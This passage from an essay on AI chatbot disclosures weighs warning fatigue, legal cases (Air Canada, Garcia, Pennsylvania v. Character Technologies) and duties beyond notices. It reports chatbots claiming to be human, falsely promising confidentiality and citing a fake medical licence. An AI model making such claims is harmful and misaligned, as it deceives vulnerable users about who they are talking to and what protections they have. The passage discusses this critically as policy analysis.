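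Warnings can still work on a large scale. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users clicked past only about 10% of the warnings about malware and fake websites, while Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which may have taught people to ignore them.

A New Yorker who talks to an AI companion from eight until midnight every night will see about 730 notices a year that it is an AI, and will already know this almost every time. If people get used to these notices as they do to security warnings, that person will soon stop noticing them and may then miss a different message in the same box.

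Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, go further, arguing that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence doesn't currently support the seemingly intuitive idea that people would become less attached if they remembered they were talking to a chatbot. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and, they believe, won't judge them or tell everyone at school.

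For such a person, a reminder could even encourage intimate disclosures, which lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer, as WUWM (2026) reports. A chatbot may make this worse by falsely promising confidentiality. Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms assured users that everything they said was confidential, although both companies' terms allowed them to use the chats for purposes such as marketing. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI doesn't correct that mistake, so users also need to be told that the chat is not confidential.

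The most serious concern is that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could harm those in crisis. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Someone in that state may be the wrong person to remind that the chatbot is in a separate world. The researchers think reminders are less risky in less emotional conversations.

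Legislators also have a reasonable case for requiring regular reminders that a chatbot is an AI. Some companion characters insist that they are human, and a notice from outside the conversation contradicts them. It interrupts someone who may have been chatting for hours. California's reminder for minors suggests taking a break, which gives the user something to do. A rule with a fixed interval is easy to enforce.

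Neither side has tested its claim directly. The opinion paper reports no experiment. In the experiment on purpose notices, permanent banners about the chatbot's identity did not make it less persuasive, but the participants only discussed policies with it for a few minutes and had no attachment to it. No published trial seems to have given reminders to some companion users and not others, then measured their loneliness and hours of use. Such a trial would be feasible, since researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use with 981 people in 2025, though it compared voice with text and one kind of conversation with another.

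From January, Washington will require reminders for minors more often than Oregon, which will create a rough experiment, and researchers should collect the data. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also want research on how reminders are worded. Until there are results, it makes sense to use separate messages to suggest a break after a long session and to tell users that the chatbot is an AI when they seem unsure.

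### Whether a notice protects the company

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied within days, but the airline refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The chatbot's message had linked to a page with the real policy.

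In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but this didn't help the airline, because the chatbot is part of its website and customers have no reason to know that one part of the site is accurate and another is not. Opening a link before acting on an answer may be good advice, but a customer's failure to do so doesn't excuse the company's mistake.

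The Air Canada decision is well known, but it came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts needn't follow it. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, and the decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot. A company that displayed a clear warning and produced its contract at the hearing might do better.

A warning gives a company less protection when its product injures someone. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product-liability law, which many courts follow, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that could reasonably have removed the risk. The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against doing this, with a picture of a worker flying through the air. The court still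 upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because there was evidence that competitors already used a safer design.

If the same rule applied to Sarah, a warning that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't excuse the pharmacy for a wrong all-clear that a simple lookup would have prevented. But a court would first have to treat the chatbot as a product and the wrong answer as a defect in it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, partly addresses whether telling users is enough. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, that its characters imitated human mannerisms, and that many insisted they were real people. The judge, who at that stage had to assume Garcia's account was true, let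 most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas or expressions in it.

The order didn't decide whether on-screen disclaimers were adequate, but it restated the Florida rule that someone who never read a product's warning can't win a claim that the company failed to warn them. A notice that nobody reads can therefore protect the company from such a claim without helping its users, but it doesn't defeat a claim that the design was defective.

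Goldman cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that courts haven't decided whether chatbots are products, how to prove that one caused a suicide, or whether the US Constitution protects their output as speech. If the Constitution does protect it, most of these claims would probably fail.

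Disclaimers are more central to Pennsylvania's suit against the same company. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State says an investigator told a character called "Emilie", which the app described as a "Doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. Emilie offered an assessment, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the company replied that its characters are fictional and that it puts "prominent disclaimers in every chat".

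The user sees a line on the screen that calls the character fictional, while the character gives a licence number. Under the FTC's 2013 guidance on online advertising, a disclosure can clarify a claim but can't cure a false one, which seems the right approach here too. The company could also have tried training its model not to claim a licence. Other companies had the same problem. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five websites claimed Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists tested them. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), advises clients that authorities are now examining whether disclaimers are effective, as well as whether they exist.

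The courts may never rule on Character.AI's disclaimers. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The bankruptcy court approved rules for selling the business (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Forty states had objected to those rules, and the auction has been moved to 1 December (Rijo, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, 2026). Bankruptcy generally pauses private claims for damages, but states can usually go on enforcing their laws. Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction and doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

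*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits against the company that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October. The case most similar to that of the man with the verapamil is probably the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If that case reaches trial, a court may have to decide how much weight to give a general warning when the answer itself was specific and confident.

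The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, but the directive doesn't cover pure information. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's wrong answer about two drugs is partly like the column and partly like a faulty program, and the Court hasn't yet decided which comparison applies.

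### Duties that protect people who don't read

A company can also have duties that work whether or not the user understands anything. For the pharmacy, they might look like this:

| Duty | What the pharmacy would do | What customers would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | Keep web search on, and keep chats out of training unless the customer opts in | What changes if they alter a setting |
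| Checks before high-stakes use | Look up both drugs in an interaction database before showing "safe" | Which medicines the check covered |
| Handover to a person | Pass difficult questions to a pharmacist | When a person has taken over, and how long the wait is |
| Loyalty | Never recommend a product because it earns more | Who pays for the service, and any conflict that remains |
| Restrictions | Refuse to calculate doses for babies | That it refuses, and where to ask instead |

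An automatic check can prevent far more errors than a notice. Suppose Sarah gives 1,000 "safe" answers and 30 are wrong, as in the pharmacy's invented test. If a fifth of customers follow the notice and call, and the pharmacist catches every mistake, 24 people still act on a wrong answer. If the program around the model first looks up each pair of medicines in a database that contains 27 of the 30 missed interactions, only 3 wrong answers reach customers. That is about 0.3%, well under the 2% at which calling was worthwhile in the earlier example. The pharmacy could then drop its advice to call, at least for customers with similar stakes. But the database can't check a medicine that nobody has mentioned, so the most important instruction on the screen would be to list every medicine the customer takes.

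Most people never open the settings, so the defaults apply to them. Companies can use this against users, for example by training on chats unless the user opts out.

Handing a customer over to a person helps only if someone is available. The pharmacy may have no one on duty at two in the morning, and a customer who doesn't know this may wait for a reply when he should be calling an emergency line. He also needs to know when a person has joined the chat, since he'll reasonably give more weight to what that person writes.

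A duty of loyalty would require a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold people's data, which he calls "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit when the company steers its users. The duty would therefore need precise rules, such as a ban on instructing a health chatbot to favour products by profit margin. Users can't tell from an answer whether the company follows these rules, so an outside audit would matter more than another notice.

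Legal restrictions are the bluntest option. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws differ considerably, and Tennessee's only forbids impersonating a professional. A full ban protects people who would never have read a warning, but it also takes away help that may work. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, improved more than people on a waiting list, although staff supervised the chatbot's messages. A ban may also lead people to use a general-purpose chatbot not designed for therapy. They would still need to be told that it isn't a therapist and whether anyone will respond in an emergency.

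### Children and people who read little

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure helps educated people most, because they are the most likely to read it and the best able to use it. For the same reason, a company that relies on notices leaves the greatest risk with children and people who read poorly, two groups with different needs.

Garcia's complaint alleged that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that the character he loved wasn't real. If that is true, no wording of the notice would have been enough. Children also can't waive a company's duties by tapping "I agree", and an age box doesn't show what a particular child understands. English law lets some children under 16 consent to medical treatment, but only after a doctor judges that the individual child understands what it involves. Chatbot companies rarely have anyone who could make that judgement.

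For children, then, protection has to come mainly from the design. Character.AI eventually accepted something like this, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats. Disclosure is still useful, but much of it should go to parents. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. A lonely 14-year-old probably won't act on a warning that "characters may start romantic conversations", but a parent can. Some children have no parent who will read the warning, though, and others confide in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents, so telling parents can't replace a safer design.

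Adults who read poorly can make their own decisions, and a company that shut them out of its chatbot for their protection would be treating them as children. They usually lack a notice they can use. The malaria vaccine trial in Mali showed that people who can't sign a form can still understand their right to withdraw. A chatbot can read a notice aloud in the user's own language, then use teach-back to check that the user understood it. This would take perhaps a minute before the user's first question about medicines, and the database check would still protect anyone whose teach-back answer was wrong.
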